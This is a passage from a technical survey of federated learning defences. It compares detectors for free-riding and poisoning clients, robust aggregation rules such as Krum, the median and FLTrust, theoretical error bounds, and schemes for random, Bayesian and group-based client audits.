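FLAME's main group would probably include a free-rider that replays the last change to the global model, because its update is close to the average of everyone else's. Lin and colleagues raised this objection to clustering defences in 2019. They also expected their own detector to catch crude backdoor attacks, whose updates vary far more than honest ones.

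The two signals conflict, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose again that honest updates in the example federation vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ in each of the 10 million parameters, and that the average barely changes between rounds.

| Client | Distance from the average update |
|---|---|
| Free-rider replaying last round's average | about 140σ |
| Poisoner shifting every parameter by half a σ | 1,581σ |
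| Typical honest client | 3,162σ |
| Honest client with rare data and twice the usual scatter | 6,325σ |

A server that rejects updates far from the average would catch a crude model-replacement attack, whose update is much farther away than any in the table. But it would have to reject almost every honest client, starting with the one that has rare data, before it caught the subtle poisoner. A server that rejects updates too close to the average would catch the replay, but only until the free-rider adds enough noise to reach 3,162σ.

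Nakamura's experiments show the same conflict between detectors. This is the share of free-riders that each score caught on the income data:

| Score | Adaptive camouflage (copies the global model) | Stochastic perturbation (adds noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation from other clients | 0% | 100% |
| Similarity to the simulated attack | 99.6% | 0% |
| Full S2-WEF | 95.4% | 87.9% |

Each score is nearly perfect against one attack and useless against the other. Using both covers both attacks but misses a few free-riders that the score suited to the attack would have caught alone. S2-WEF targets only free-riders, though, and Nakamura didn't test it on poisoners.

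Honest clients can be mistaken for malicious ones, which makes the thresholds harder to set. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) points out that clients with low-quality data can look malicious, and treats them as a separate "unreliable" group whose data is still worth using. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) finds that existing detectors often misclassify honest clients, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together.

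Non-IID data can also expose a free-rider. When honest clients are widely scattered, none of them is close to the average, so a client that is close to it stands out. This may be why update length became a better signal on the 100-label photographs in Recasens and colleagues' tests, where F1 rose from 0.60 with IID data to 0.92 with very uneven data. On the ten-label photographs, F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.56, so a server can't rely on uneven data to improve detection.

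A more promising approach is to look for something that one kind of cheat can't avoid. A free-rider skips the training, so the canaries test whether a participant has trained. A poisoner has to teach the model its hidden task, and *DeMAC Towards Detecting Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning System* builds a detector based on that need. But a free-rider has no hidden task, and a poisoner may well have trained on the canaries, so a server that has to catch both would need both checks.

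### What each detector needs

| Detector | Clean labelled data | Prior training | History | Extra work or traffic for clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STD-DAGMM | No | Yes, an autoencoder | No | None |
| WEF-Defense | No | No | All earlier tables | Upload a table of counts |
| S2-WEF | No | No | Last two global models | Upload a table of counts |
| FRIDA, canaries | Yes, on the server | No | No | Download the canaries and train on them |
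| FRIDA, label mix | No | A little, on random noise | Previous round, for the consistency check | None |
| PASS | Yes, on the clients | No | Running scores | Download and test every other update |
| FLDetector | No | No | Earlier updates from each client | None |
| FLAME | No | No | No | None |

The entry for STD-DAGMM's training needs qualifying because the two studies trained the autoencoder differently. Nakamura trained it beforehand on honest updates, and suggests that it did badly partly because the clients' data had changed by the time of the test. Lin and colleagues trained theirs on the submitted updates, including those from free-riders. This doesn't require updates known to be honest, but if there are many free-riders, the autoencoder can learn to treat their fake updates as normal.

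FLDetector has to store at least the last update from every client, which takes 40 GB in the example federation. It also needs clients that return often, such as hospitals rather than phones. S2-WEF needs little storage, but it compares every pair of clients' tables, which Nakamura considers impractical for very large federations.

All eight methods need individual updates or information about them, so none works under ordinary secure aggregation. Recasens and colleagues suggest two servers, one that holds the clients' identities and one that receives their updates without names. This protects the clients only as long as the two servers don't share their information.

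## Can the server combine updates safely without auditing anyone?

With robust aggregation, the server replaces the average with a combining rule whose result a minority of clients can't move very far, whatever they send. The server therefore doesn't need to identify the cheating clients, a task in which detectors make some mistakes.

The server can't make averaging safe by choosing better weights. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server adds up the updates with any fixed weights, a single client that knows the other updates can set the result to anything it chooses. In this field, a "Byzantine" client is one that may send anything at all.

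### Five rules and one bad update

Suppose five clients train a model with one parameter and send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10. The 10 comes from an attacker. The average is 2.84, more than twice the largest honest update.

For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one, which is 1.1 here. For the trimmed mean, it drops the *k* largest and *k* smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With *k* = 1, that leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.1. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both rules.

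Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one client's whole update and ignores the others. If the server expects at most *f* attackers among *n* clients, it gives each client the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over the $n-f-2$ updates closest to client *i*'s. The lowest score wins. With *f* = 1, each of the five clients has two neighbours. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.02, while the attacker scores about 157. Krum breaks ties by client number, so the server uses 1.0.

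Norm clipping keeps every client but shortens any update longer than a limit *τ*:

$$\Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

With a limit of 2, the attacker's 10 becomes 2 and the average is 1.24. A variant called centred clipping measures each update's distance from a guess at the honest average instead of from zero.

FLTrust requires some data of the server's own. In the method of Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, the server trains on a small, clean dataset in every round, which gives it an update $\Delta_0$ to compare with the clients'. Each client gets a trust score, the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

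$$TS_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

In FLTrust, the server rescales every client's update to the length of the server's own update, then averages them, weighted by trust score. In a model with two parameters, if the server's update is (1, 0), a client that sends (2, 0) gets a trust score of 1, one that sends (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.6, and an attacker that sends (−10, 0) gets 0. The attacker therefore has no influence on the combined update, which is (0.85, 0.3).

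| Rule | Work for *n* clients and *d* parameters | Attackers tolerated | What the server must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | *n* · *d* | Under half | Nothing |
| Trimmed mean | *n* · *d* · log *n* | Up to *k*, which must be under half | *k* |
| Krum | *n*² · *d* | *f*, where 2*f* + 2 < *n* | *f* |
| Centred clipping | *n* · *d* | 10%, in the published proof | The limit and a starting guess |
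| FLTrust | *n* · *d*, plus the server's own training | Any number, under strong assumptions | Clean labelled data |

In the example federation, computing the median requires reading 10 billion numbers, and sorting them for the trimmed mean takes roughly 100 billion comparisons. Both take little computation compared with the clients' training. Krum has to compare every pair of models, and FLTrust adds about as much training as one extra client. All five rules need the individual updates, so they don't work under ordinary secure aggregation. Clients could clip their own updates before encrypting them, but an attacker would skip that step.

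The proof that FLTrust tolerates malicious clients relies on strong assumptions. The clients' data and the server's data must come from the same distribution, each client must take a single training step per round, and the error must be a bowl-shaped function with one minimum. Cao and colleagues also tested the rule on neural networks, which don't meet the last condition. A digit-recognition model had an error rate of 4% when 60% of clients colluded in an attack tailored to FLTrust, the same rate as plain averaging gave with no attack. The server needed fewer than 100 examples of its own, which an operator can often collect. For Gboard, Google has its employees type the text.

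### The honest client that sends a 3

If an honest hospital with rare cases sends a 3 in place of the attacker's 10, all five updates are genuine, and the server should use their average, 1.44. But the median and the trimmed mean are still 1.1, and Krum still picks 1.0, so the hospital's patients have no more influence on the model than the attacker's made-up number did.

Clipping at 2 again gives 1.24, so the hospital's update counts only partly. The server could raise the limit to 3 and count it in full, but an attacker's update could then also count for as much as 3. FLTrust can exclude the hospital's update entirely. If that update is (0, 5) and the server's is (1, 0), the two are at right angles, so the hospital's trust score is zero. This could easily happen if the server's own dataset contains none of the rare cases.

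Using the median to combine updates can ignore nearly half the clients. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes a federation in which clients hold either +1 or −1 in almost equal numbers. With 501 clients at +1 and 500 at −1, the average is about 0.001, but the median is 1 because one more client holds +1.

They also trained a digit-recognition model with 20 clients and no attackers. Some digits were much rarer than others, and in the uneven version the clients held different digits.

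| Rule | Accuracy, evenly mixed data | Accuracy, uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains that when honest updates form several clusters, this point can be a compromise that matches no client's direction.

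Karimireddy and colleagues say the three weak results came from models that learned only the two or three most common digits. A model that recognized only three of the ten digits would score at most about 30% on a balanced test, so the test images must have been mostly common digits too. The accuracy figures therefore understate how badly the models performed for clients with rare digits.

*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) calls this standing loss the "robustness tax". Even when nobody attacks, Krum discards a fixed number of clients and clipping shortens honest updates. Centred clipping caused no visible loss in the test above, but its scores were so close to the plain average's that it may hardly have clipped anything.

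### The error that no rule can avoid

Even a cleverer rule can't tell the hospital's 3 from an attacker's 3 if it uses only the updates. Suppose exactly one of five clients is known to be malicious, and the server receives 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3. If the 3 is fake, the honest average is 1.05. If the 3 is honest and the 0.9 is fake, the honest average is 1.575. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases and must give the same answer, so it will be wrong by at least 0.26 in one of them.

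Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this kind of argument into a lower bound for every possible algorithm. They first limit how much honest clients may differ. Let $L_i$ be the error of the model on client *i*'s data, $L_H$ the average error over the set *H* of honest clients, and $\nabla$ the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the error's rise. The condition is that for every model *w*,

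$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w) \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla L_H(w) \rVert^2$$

*G* is the disagreement that remains even at the best shared model, and *B* measures how much it grows as the model moves away from there. The bound also assumes that $L_H$ is smooth and strongly convex (a bowl with one minimum), that *G* is above zero, and that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Then any algorithm that works for every federation fitting this description has a worst-case excess error *ε* of at least

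$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{f}{n - (2 + B^2)f} \cdot G^2$$

where *μ* measures how steeply curved the bowl is. More training doesn't help, because the uncertainty about who is honest remains.

The bound also lowers the share of attackers that any rule can tolerate, from one half to $1/(2+B^2)$. With 100 attackers among 1,000 clients, the middle fraction is 1/8 if *B* is zero and 1 if $B^2$ is 7. At $B^2 = 8$, no algorithm can guarantee anything. The "under half" in the table of rules is therefore a best case. Karimireddy and colleagues had already proved a simpler bound for when *B* is zero, with an error proportional to the share of attackers and to $G^2$.

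These are worst cases. If one model can fit every client's data perfectly, *G* is zero and the bound disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues expect most large neural networks to achieve such a fit, but it seems doubtful for keyboards, where no single prediction suits everyone.

Attackers also do some unavoidable harm when all the data is IID, because honest updates still vary by chance. Yin and colleagues showed that for strongly convex problems, the error in the learned parameters can't fall below roughly

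$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_k}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_k\, m}}$$

for *m* clients with $n_k$ examples each, of which a share *α* is malicious. In the example federation with 10% attackers, the terms are about 0.004 and 0.001, leaving out constant factors. The attackers' share of the error is about three times the ordinary error from having limited data. The trimmed mean comes close to this limit.

### Mixing the updates first

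If honest updates differ too much, the server can make them more alike before applying an aggregation rule. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server randomly divides the clients into small groups, averages the updates in each group, and applies the rule to those averages.

When the clients' updates are +1 and −1, averaging them in random pairs before taking the median corrects the result. About half the pairs contain one of each and average zero, a quarter average +1, and a quarter average −1, so the median is zero, the correct value. In the digit experiment without attackers, pairing raised the median's accuracy on uneven data from 80.4% to 95.6%, and Krum's from 89.9% to 93.3%.

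However, grouping lets an attacker spoil its whole group. If 100 of 1,000 clients are malicious, they can contaminate up to 100 of the 500 pairs, which doubles their share to 20%. In groups of five, they could contaminate 100 of 200 groups, and no median is reliable when half its inputs are contaminated. The server therefore has to balance protecting unusual clients against tolerating more attackers.

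Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, objected that random grouping depends too much on chance. They proposed nearest-neighbour mixing instead, in which the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the aggregation rule. This takes about as much computation as Krum, and the server has to estimate $f$, the number of attackers.

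To compare rules in theory, they bound the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average by *κ* times the variance of the honest updates. With 100 attackers among 1,000 clients, and leaving out constant factors, the smallest possible *κ* is 0.125. The trimmed mean's *κ* is 0.14, Krum's is 1.1 and the median's is 1.3. With no attackers, the trimmed mean's *κ* drops to zero if the server knows this and stops trimming. Krum's and the median's drop only to 1, which fits their losses in the attack-free digit test.

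Mixing changes *κ* to at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1)$$

With 1,000 clients, the factor in front is 0.08 when 1% are malicious and 0.89 when 10% are, so the guaranteed improvement is large only when attackers are rare.

In practice it helped more than that. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit model with 17 clients, four of them malicious, on very unevenly split data, and ran five attacks, including label flipping and an optimised version of the one from *A Little Is Enough*. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.0%. The table gives each rule's accuracy under whichever attack hurt it most:

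| Rule | Alone | After random grouping | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Krum alone did no better than guessing. Mixing made it much more accurate, but even the best combination was still 19 points below the attack-free result. These figures are the highest accuracies reached during training, so the finished models may have been worse.

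Mixing has since become a normal precaution in experiments. *ProDiGy* (2025) adds it to the older rules before comparing its own method with them.

### What newer tests add

*Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tested an untargeted poisoning attack on MNIST digits. When 20% to 30% of clients were attackers, accuracy stayed above 98% with the geometric median, plain averaging and FoolsGold (a rule that gives less weight to clients whose updates are too alike), close to what the other digit experiments reached without any attack. At 40%, accuracy fell to 92.9% with plain averaging, about 94% with FoolsGold and about 88% with the geometric median.

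Doing worse than no defence counts against a robust rule, but the attack was evidently weak, since one determined client can ruin a plain average. The test therefore shows more about how rules behave under mild interference than about how well they protect against a serious attacker. The paper left out Krum because its accuracy could fall to nearly zero if it chose a single malicious update.

Backdoors are a separate problem. *LiBRA* (2026) tested the median and the trimmed mean against backdoors triggered by changed pixels, using evenly mixed data, the easiest case for both rules. Neither resisted the backdoors in any configuration. In one set of tests with a single-pixel trigger, ordinary accuracy under the trimmed mean stayed at 82% to 90% while the backdoor worked 88% to nearly 100% of the time, so an operator checking only accuracy would have missed the attack.

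Attackers can also design their updates around a known rule, and *FoggyTrust* (2026) still lists Krum, the median and the trimmed mean as vulnerable to this. PoisonedFL defeats the median and clipping even when the attacker doesn't know the rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues found in simulations of phone federations that the rules do much better when attackers are rare.

### Half of which clients?

The limit of one half applies to the clients in each round, not to the whole federation. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients per round, at least five of the ten will be malicious in about 3% of rounds, or about 16 rounds out of 500. With 1,000 clients per round, malicious clients would practically never make up half of a round.

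A few bad rounds can do lasting damage. In *FL-WBC* (2021), Sun, Li and colleagues attacked a clothing classifier that trained with ten clients per round. When five of the ten were malicious, the median and the trimmed mean largely failed to stop the attack. The planted mistakes persisted in later rounds that had no attackers, because honest training barely changed the parameters involved.

Very small federations have the opposite problem, since each member is a large share of the total. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) uses four clients, and at that size the median and the trimmed mean become the same rule, the average of the two middle values. Krum's guarantee needs at least five clients to cover a single attacker, so it would not protect the four centres of the Cancer AI Alliance. The server could still run Krum with *f* = 1, but it would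 then score each update by its distance to only one neighbour. Two colluding members could send identical updates, which would score zero, and Krum would select one of them every round.

Both Krum and the trimmed mean also require the server to guess the number of attackers. If the guess is too low, attackers' updates can get through, and if it is too high, the server discards more honest updates. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) found that both rules could perform poorly under some attacks when the server assumed the maximum number of attackers as a precaution.

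### Free-riders pass straight through

These rules guard against updates that are far from the rest, so they usually miss a free-rider's update, which tends to be close to the others. If a free-rider sends 1.05 and the honest participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the average, the median and the trimmed mean are all 1.05. Clipping doesn't change the free-rider's update either, because it only shortens long updates.

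FLTrust may help a free-rider that replays the last change in the global model. Early in training, the replay points in much the same direction as the server's own update, so it gets a high trust score. The server then scales it up to the length of its own update. Cao and colleagues included this step because they expected small updates to come mostly from honest clients, but it also hides the replay's small size, which could help identify it. Pure random noise gets almost no weight, because in 10 million dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to the server's update.

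Krum may select the free-rider's update over the honest ones. Suppose honest updates in the example federation vary by σ in each parameter. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 20 million σ², but between a replay of the average and an honest update it is only about 10 million σ². The free-rider's score is therefore about half of any other participant's, and Krum selects the update with the lowest score. If the free-rider replays the same update every round, Krum keeps selecting it and the model keeps taking the same step until the average honest update is about 3,162σ away from the replayed one.

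Late in training, Krum could select the update of a client that returns the model unchanged. Honest updates are then nearly at right angles to each other. If each has length ℓ, the squared distance between two of them is about 2ℓ², but the squared distance from zero to any of them is only ℓ². Krum would choose the zero update, so one idle client could stop a federation of 1,000 from improving its model. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case, since it requires honest updates to vary little compared with the length of their average. Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates, would dilute the free-rider's contribution but still include it.

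This result comes from arithmetic, and the nearest experiment is Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, in which five of 25 clients copy one honest client's update. No filter can reject the copies without also rejecting the original. When the digits were evenly mixed across clients, every rule stayed above 90% accuracy. When they were unevenly distributed, plain averaging reached 92.7% and centred clipping 91.5%, but the median fell to 64.3% and Krum to 37.3%. The mimics choose the client whose copied update will do the most damage and need to see that update, whereas an ordinary free-rider has only the global model. Still, clients that contributed nothing of their own did far more harm under the median and Krum than under plain averaging.

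Even if a rule gave every fake update zero weight, the free-rider would still receive the global model, as it does under S2-WEF. To withhold the model, the server has to know which clients didn't train, which requires checking at least some of them.

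## Is it enough to audit only some participants?

Auditing every client uses a lot of resources mainly when the auditor repeats the training. Testing all 1,000 local models in the example federation on 2,000 examples takes a graphics processor a few seconds, so skipping some of those tests saves little time. Full training records from every client take up 2.4 TB per round, and checking them means repeating 3 million training passes. Requesting records from a random 5% of clients reduces this to 120 GB and 150,000 passes.

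### What random checks catch

Suppose the server audits each client with a probability of 5% in every round, and the audit never makes a mistake. A free-rider that cheats in all of 50 rounds escapes only if the server never picks it, so the chance of catching it is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

Clients that cheat less often are much safer:

| Client | Rounds in which it cheats | Chance that the server catches it |
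|---|---|---|
| Free-rider that never trains | 50 | 92% |
| Dynamic free-rider that trains in every other round | 25 | 72% |
| Phone that takes part twice and cheats both times | 2 | 10% |
| Poisoner that attacks once | 1 | 5% |

A single client can use model replacement to plant a backdoor in one round, so a 5% audit rate would miss 95% of these attacks. Large groups of attackers are easier to detect. If 100 clients poison the same round, the server audits about five of them, and the chance that it audits none is below 1%. It would then detect the attack after one round, but about 95 attackers would remain in the federation.

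The server has to wait until the local models arrive before choosing whom to audit. If clients knew the choice beforehand, a free-rider would train only when it was going to be audited. Every client has to keep its records until the server announces its choice, and these take up 2.4 GB per round in the example federation.

Random training audits protect privacy less than a 5% audit rate might seem to. An auditor that repeats the training needs the client's data, and an honest hospital has the same 92% chance of being picked at least once in 50 rounds. Over 500 rounds, the hospital would almost certainly have to hand over its records.

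### How large does the penalty have to be?

A low audit rate can still discourage cheating if the penalty is high enough. Let *s* be what a client saves by skipping one round of training, *a* the audit rate, *d* the share of audited cheats that the audit detects, and *P* the penalty. Cheating for one round costs the client *adP* on average, so honesty pays if

$$a \cdot d \cdot P > s$$

With an audit rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, a free-rider is caught 4% of the time, so the penalty must exceed 25 times what the client saves by not training. If a round of training costs a client $2, the penalty must be more than $50.

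False positives raise this figure slightly, because an honest client also risks the penalty. If the audit wrongly flags a share *f* of the honest clients it checks, the condition becomes

$$a \cdot (d - f) \cdot P > s$$

With *f* at 10%, the penalty must exceed about 29 times the saving. Honest clients would then lose, on average, an amount equal to 14% of their training costs to undeserved penalties, and some might leave as a result.

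Excluding a client for cheating is a weak penalty near the end of training, because the client already has a nearly finished model. A deposit that the client loses if it cheats still works at that stage.

For poisoners, *s* is the gain from a successful attack, which may be unrelated to the cost of training. Deterring a competitor that expects to gain $1 million from a single poisoned round would take a penalty of more than $25 million. If an attacker has hacked an honest hospital, the hospital would pay the penalty instead of the attacker.

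### Cheap new identities

A client that can rejoin under a new name for $1 has no reason to pay a $50 penalty. The server can therefore make a cheating client lose at most the cost of a new identity plus any deposit already paid. If new accounts are free and there is no deposit, no audit rate below 100% will deter free-riding.

The server could make new identities harder to establish by auditing every newcomer in each of its first 26 rounds. If those audits were reliable, a participant would have to do 26 rounds of real training for each new identity, just above the required 25. This could work for hospitals that stay for hundreds of rounds, but a phone that takes part only twice would be audited as a newcomer both times.

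Soomro and colleagues try to prevent duplicate registrations by deriving each client's identity from its device's MAC address, a number that identifies network hardware. Software can change this address on many devices, so it does little to stop a determined attacker. The fake phones that Xie and colleagues run on a laptop could each report a different address. Cross-device systems that keep no client identifiers can't exclude a cheating client for longer than one round.

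### From cheap suspicion to expensive proof

Instead of choosing clients for training audits at random, the server can use cheap model audits to decide who deserves one. Su and colleagues call their version HiAudit-FL. It works as follows:

1. The clients train and upload their models as usual, and the server averages them.
2. The server picks some clients and runs a model audit on each. The audit gives the wrong answer with probability *q*.
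3. It updates the probability of every possible combination of honest and malicious clients.
4. It repeats these steps, choosing new clients to audit each round, until one combination is more probable than a set threshold, such as 80%.
5. It then pauses training and runs training audits on the clients that this combination marks as malicious.
6. It expels those that fail, repairs the global model and resumes training.

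The update in step 3 is Bayes' rule. If $\varphi_j$ is the probability of combination *j*, then

$$\varphi_j(t) = \frac{\varphi_j(t-1)\,\vartheta_j(t)}{\sum_i \varphi_i(t-1)\,\vartheta_i(t)}$$

where $\vartheta_j(t)$ is the probability of getting this round's audit results if combination *j* is true. Each result that agrees with the combination contributes a factor of 1 − *q*, and each that disagrees contributes *q*.

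If audits of a client have an error rate of 20%, each positive result multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the server starts with even odds, two positive results raise them to 16 to 1, a 94% probability of guilt. A negative result divides the odds by 4.

The server's conclusions depend heavily on the probabilities it starts with. Su and colleagues give every combination of honest and malicious clients the same initial probability, which implies that each client has a 50% chance of being malicious. If only one client in 100 is malicious, three positive audits in a row raise the probability that a client is malicious to only 39%.

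### What the HiAudit-FL simulation found

Su and colleagues simulated five clients with 100 examples each and ran 100 tests for each share of malicious clients. They counted a test as misjudged if the system judged an honest client to be malicious or left a malicious one in the federation. They used trial and error to train a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images, to choose which clients to audit in each round.

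| Malicious clients | Misjudged, HiAudit-FL | Misjudged, clients picked at random | Total cost compared with training audits for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 53% lower |
| 40% | 8% | 13% | 32.5% lower |
| 60% | 9% | 12% | 12% lower |
| 80% | 6% | 12% | Slightly higher |

Model audits alone misjudged 35% to 40% of tests, so the training audits clearly helped. The trained selection made 28 errors in 400 tests, compared with 48 for random selection. That advantage is probably real, but it seems small given the added complexity.

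Auditing only some clients saves less as malicious clients become more common, because more clients need a training audit. When four of five are malicious, almost every client needs one.

These percentages also depend on the assumed costs, which are negligible for model audits compared with training audits. If computing were the only cost, auditing one suspect out of five would save about 80%, but the reported saving is 53%. The difference must come mostly from training audits of honest suspects or from "retention", the rewards and intellectual property that the federation loses to malicious clients while it gathers evidence. The paper's list of simulation settings omits values for retention costs, so it is hard to tell how the savings would change in a real federation.

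### Would it work with more clients?

Five clients have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, but 30 clients have more than a billion. A server that stores a probability for each combination would soon run out of memory.

If the starting probabilities are equal and audit errors are independent, the probability of a combination is the product of the individual clients' probabilities, so the server can store 30 numbers and calculate the rest when it needs them. The selection network is harder to fix because it chooses among all possible groups of clients to audit, and the number of groups also doubles with each additional client.

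The stopping rule causes a more basic difficulty, because a combination is right only if it is right about every client. To make a combination of five clients 80% probable, the server has to be about 96% sure of each client. With 30 clients, it has to be 99.3% sure of each. In the example federation, an audit with a 20% error rate would have to examine nearly every client at least six times, even if none of its results were wrong. That is more than 6,000 model audits before the first training audit. The server could act much sooner if it sent each client to a training audit once that client's probability of guilt passed 80%.

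Su and colleagues also overstate what repeated audits achieve. They say that *k* audits of the same client raise the accuracy from 1 − *q* to

$$1 - q^k$$

This formula gives the chance that at least one of the *k* audits is right. That differs from the chance that the server reaches the right verdict, because the server has no way to identify which audits are right. With *q* = 0.2 and three audits, the formula gives 99.2%, but a majority vote is right only 89.6% of the time. The Bayesian calculation doesn't use this formula, so the simulation results don't depend on it.

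### Clients that change their behaviour

HiAudit-FL assumes that clients who are malicious in the first round stay malicious and that honest clients stay honest. A dynamic free-rider can exploit this by training properly at the start. If audits have a 20% error rate, three clean ones raise the odds that the client is honest from even to 64 to 1, and the server then needs three positive audits to bring them back to even. Giving each client a small probability of switching between rounds would make old evidence count for less. The equations include this probability, but Su and colleagues set it to zero.

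Auditing is even less likely to stop a poisoner that attacks only once, because the server averages the models before it audits them and needs several rounds to flag a participant as suspicious.

SecureDyn-FL, a system proposed by Soomro and colleagues, trains a detector of attacks on networks of connected devices. Its auditor looks directly for changes in clients' behaviour. It sorts the clients' updates into clusters, measures how far each update lies from the centre of its cluster, and compares this distance with the same client's distance in the previous round. A sudden jump counts against the client. Depending on how far an update departs from the usual pattern, the auditor accepts it, gives it less weight or rejects it.

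The paper also says that "selective auditing" reduces computation and communication without making detection worse, but it gives this only one sentence. It doesn't explain how the auditor would select clients, and it reports no measured saving. In its formula, the auditor's computation still grows with the total number of clients, which suggests that the auditor checks every client.

Selective auditing would also make it harder to compare a client's behavior between rounds. An auditor that picked 5% of clients at random each round would examine a given client in two consecutive rounds only once in 400 rounds on average. Soomro and colleagues tested 20 clients that all took part in every round, assumed the auditor was fully trustworthy, and left collusion and adaptive attacks for later work.

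### Testing several clients at once

Laboratories can screen for a rare infection by mixing several people's samples and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the group. Similarly, in federated learning, the server can average the models of a group of clients and test the average.

Suppose the server tests 1,000 clients in groups of ten, then tests every member of each positive group individually. If the tests are perfect and 1% of clients are malicious, the server needs about 196 tests instead of 1,000. With 10% malicious clients, it needs about 751. With 30%, it needs about 1,072, because almost every group contains a malicious client and the group tests rule out very few clients.

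Testing clients individually requires the server to see each client's model. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by placing each client in several overlapping groups and identifying the culprits from the group results. Clients use secure aggregation within each group, so the server sees only their combined model.

For example, three groups are enough to find one malicious client among seven:

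| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Every client belongs to a different combination of groups. If there is only one cheat, and groups A and B test positive while C tests negative, the cheat must be client 3. The same scheme could find one cheat among 1,000 clients with ten tests.

However, clients 1 and 2 cheating together would produce the same results as client 3 cheating alone, so the server might blame an innocent client. Testing more groups reduces this ambiguity. Xhemrishi and colleagues borrow their groupings from error-correcting codes, which can locate damaged digits in a message. Their method also allows for tests that give wrong results.

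If every group tests positive, the results don't show which clients are malicious, and FedGT flags them all. In the seven-client example, the probability of this is 14% with one malicious client, 57% with two and 91% with three. Larger federations can use better groupings, but FedGT still needs some groups with no malicious clients.

### Larger groups hide more

A larger group protects privacy better but makes a poisoned update harder to detect. If a poisoner shifts its update by δ, the average of a group of *g* clients shifts by δ/*g*. The random variation in that average also falls, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{g}$, so the shift becomes $\sqrt{g}$ times smaller relative to the variation. That is ten times smaller in a group of 100, and more than 22 times smaller in the groups of about 500 that the ten-test scheme uses for 1,000 clients.

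Crude model replacement would still stand out in the average of a ten-client group. An attacker that multiplies its change by 1,000 to offset dilution in the full average moves the group's average 100 times as far as it intended to move the global model. But a free-rider that returns the global model unchanged shortens the group's average update by only about 10%, which could easily happen by chance.

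Overlapping groups also leak some information, because the server can subtract one sum from another. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that FedGT gives clients the same privacy as secure aggregation over *r* clients, where *r* is the smallest number of clients whose models the server can isolate by combining the group sums. In the seven-client example, *r* is four.

Their proof covers only the group sums, though. Suppose the server removes client 3 and receives the sum of the other six for the final average. If those six send the same local models again, the server can subtract group C's sum to get the sum of clients 1 and 2 alone, which reduces the protection from four clients to two.

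Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and images of skin lesions. In a test on the photographs with 15 clients and a label-flipping attack, FedGT reduced the attack's success far more than a version of the geometric median did and needed less communication. They considered only data poisoning in federations of organisations with a moderate number of clients, where the server can choose the groups carefully.

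### Waiting for an alarm

A server can also run a quick check every round and inspect more closely only when something looks wrong. Han, Wu and colleagues argue in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, a workshop paper from February 2026, that attacks on real federations are rare, so a defence shouldn't interfere with ordinary rounds. Their system, CustodianFL, has two stages.

The alarm measures the cosine similarity of every local model to the last global model and to the same client's previous model. If any of these similarities falls below a threshold, the server moves on to the second stage. There it measures how far each local model lies from the last global model, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances, and removes every client whose distance exceeds

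$$\mu + \lambda\sigma$$

Both stages use only the model's second-to-last layer, which in one test network has 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters. The checks therefore require very little computation, but the server still needs access to every client's model in every round.

Han and colleagues tested malicious clients that sent random weights or zeros, flipped labels, or used model replacement. With four malicious clients out of ten and a threshold of 0.5, the alarm was right at least 93% of the time. Model accuracy stayed close to that of a federation without attacks, including when attacks occurred in only some of the 100 rounds.

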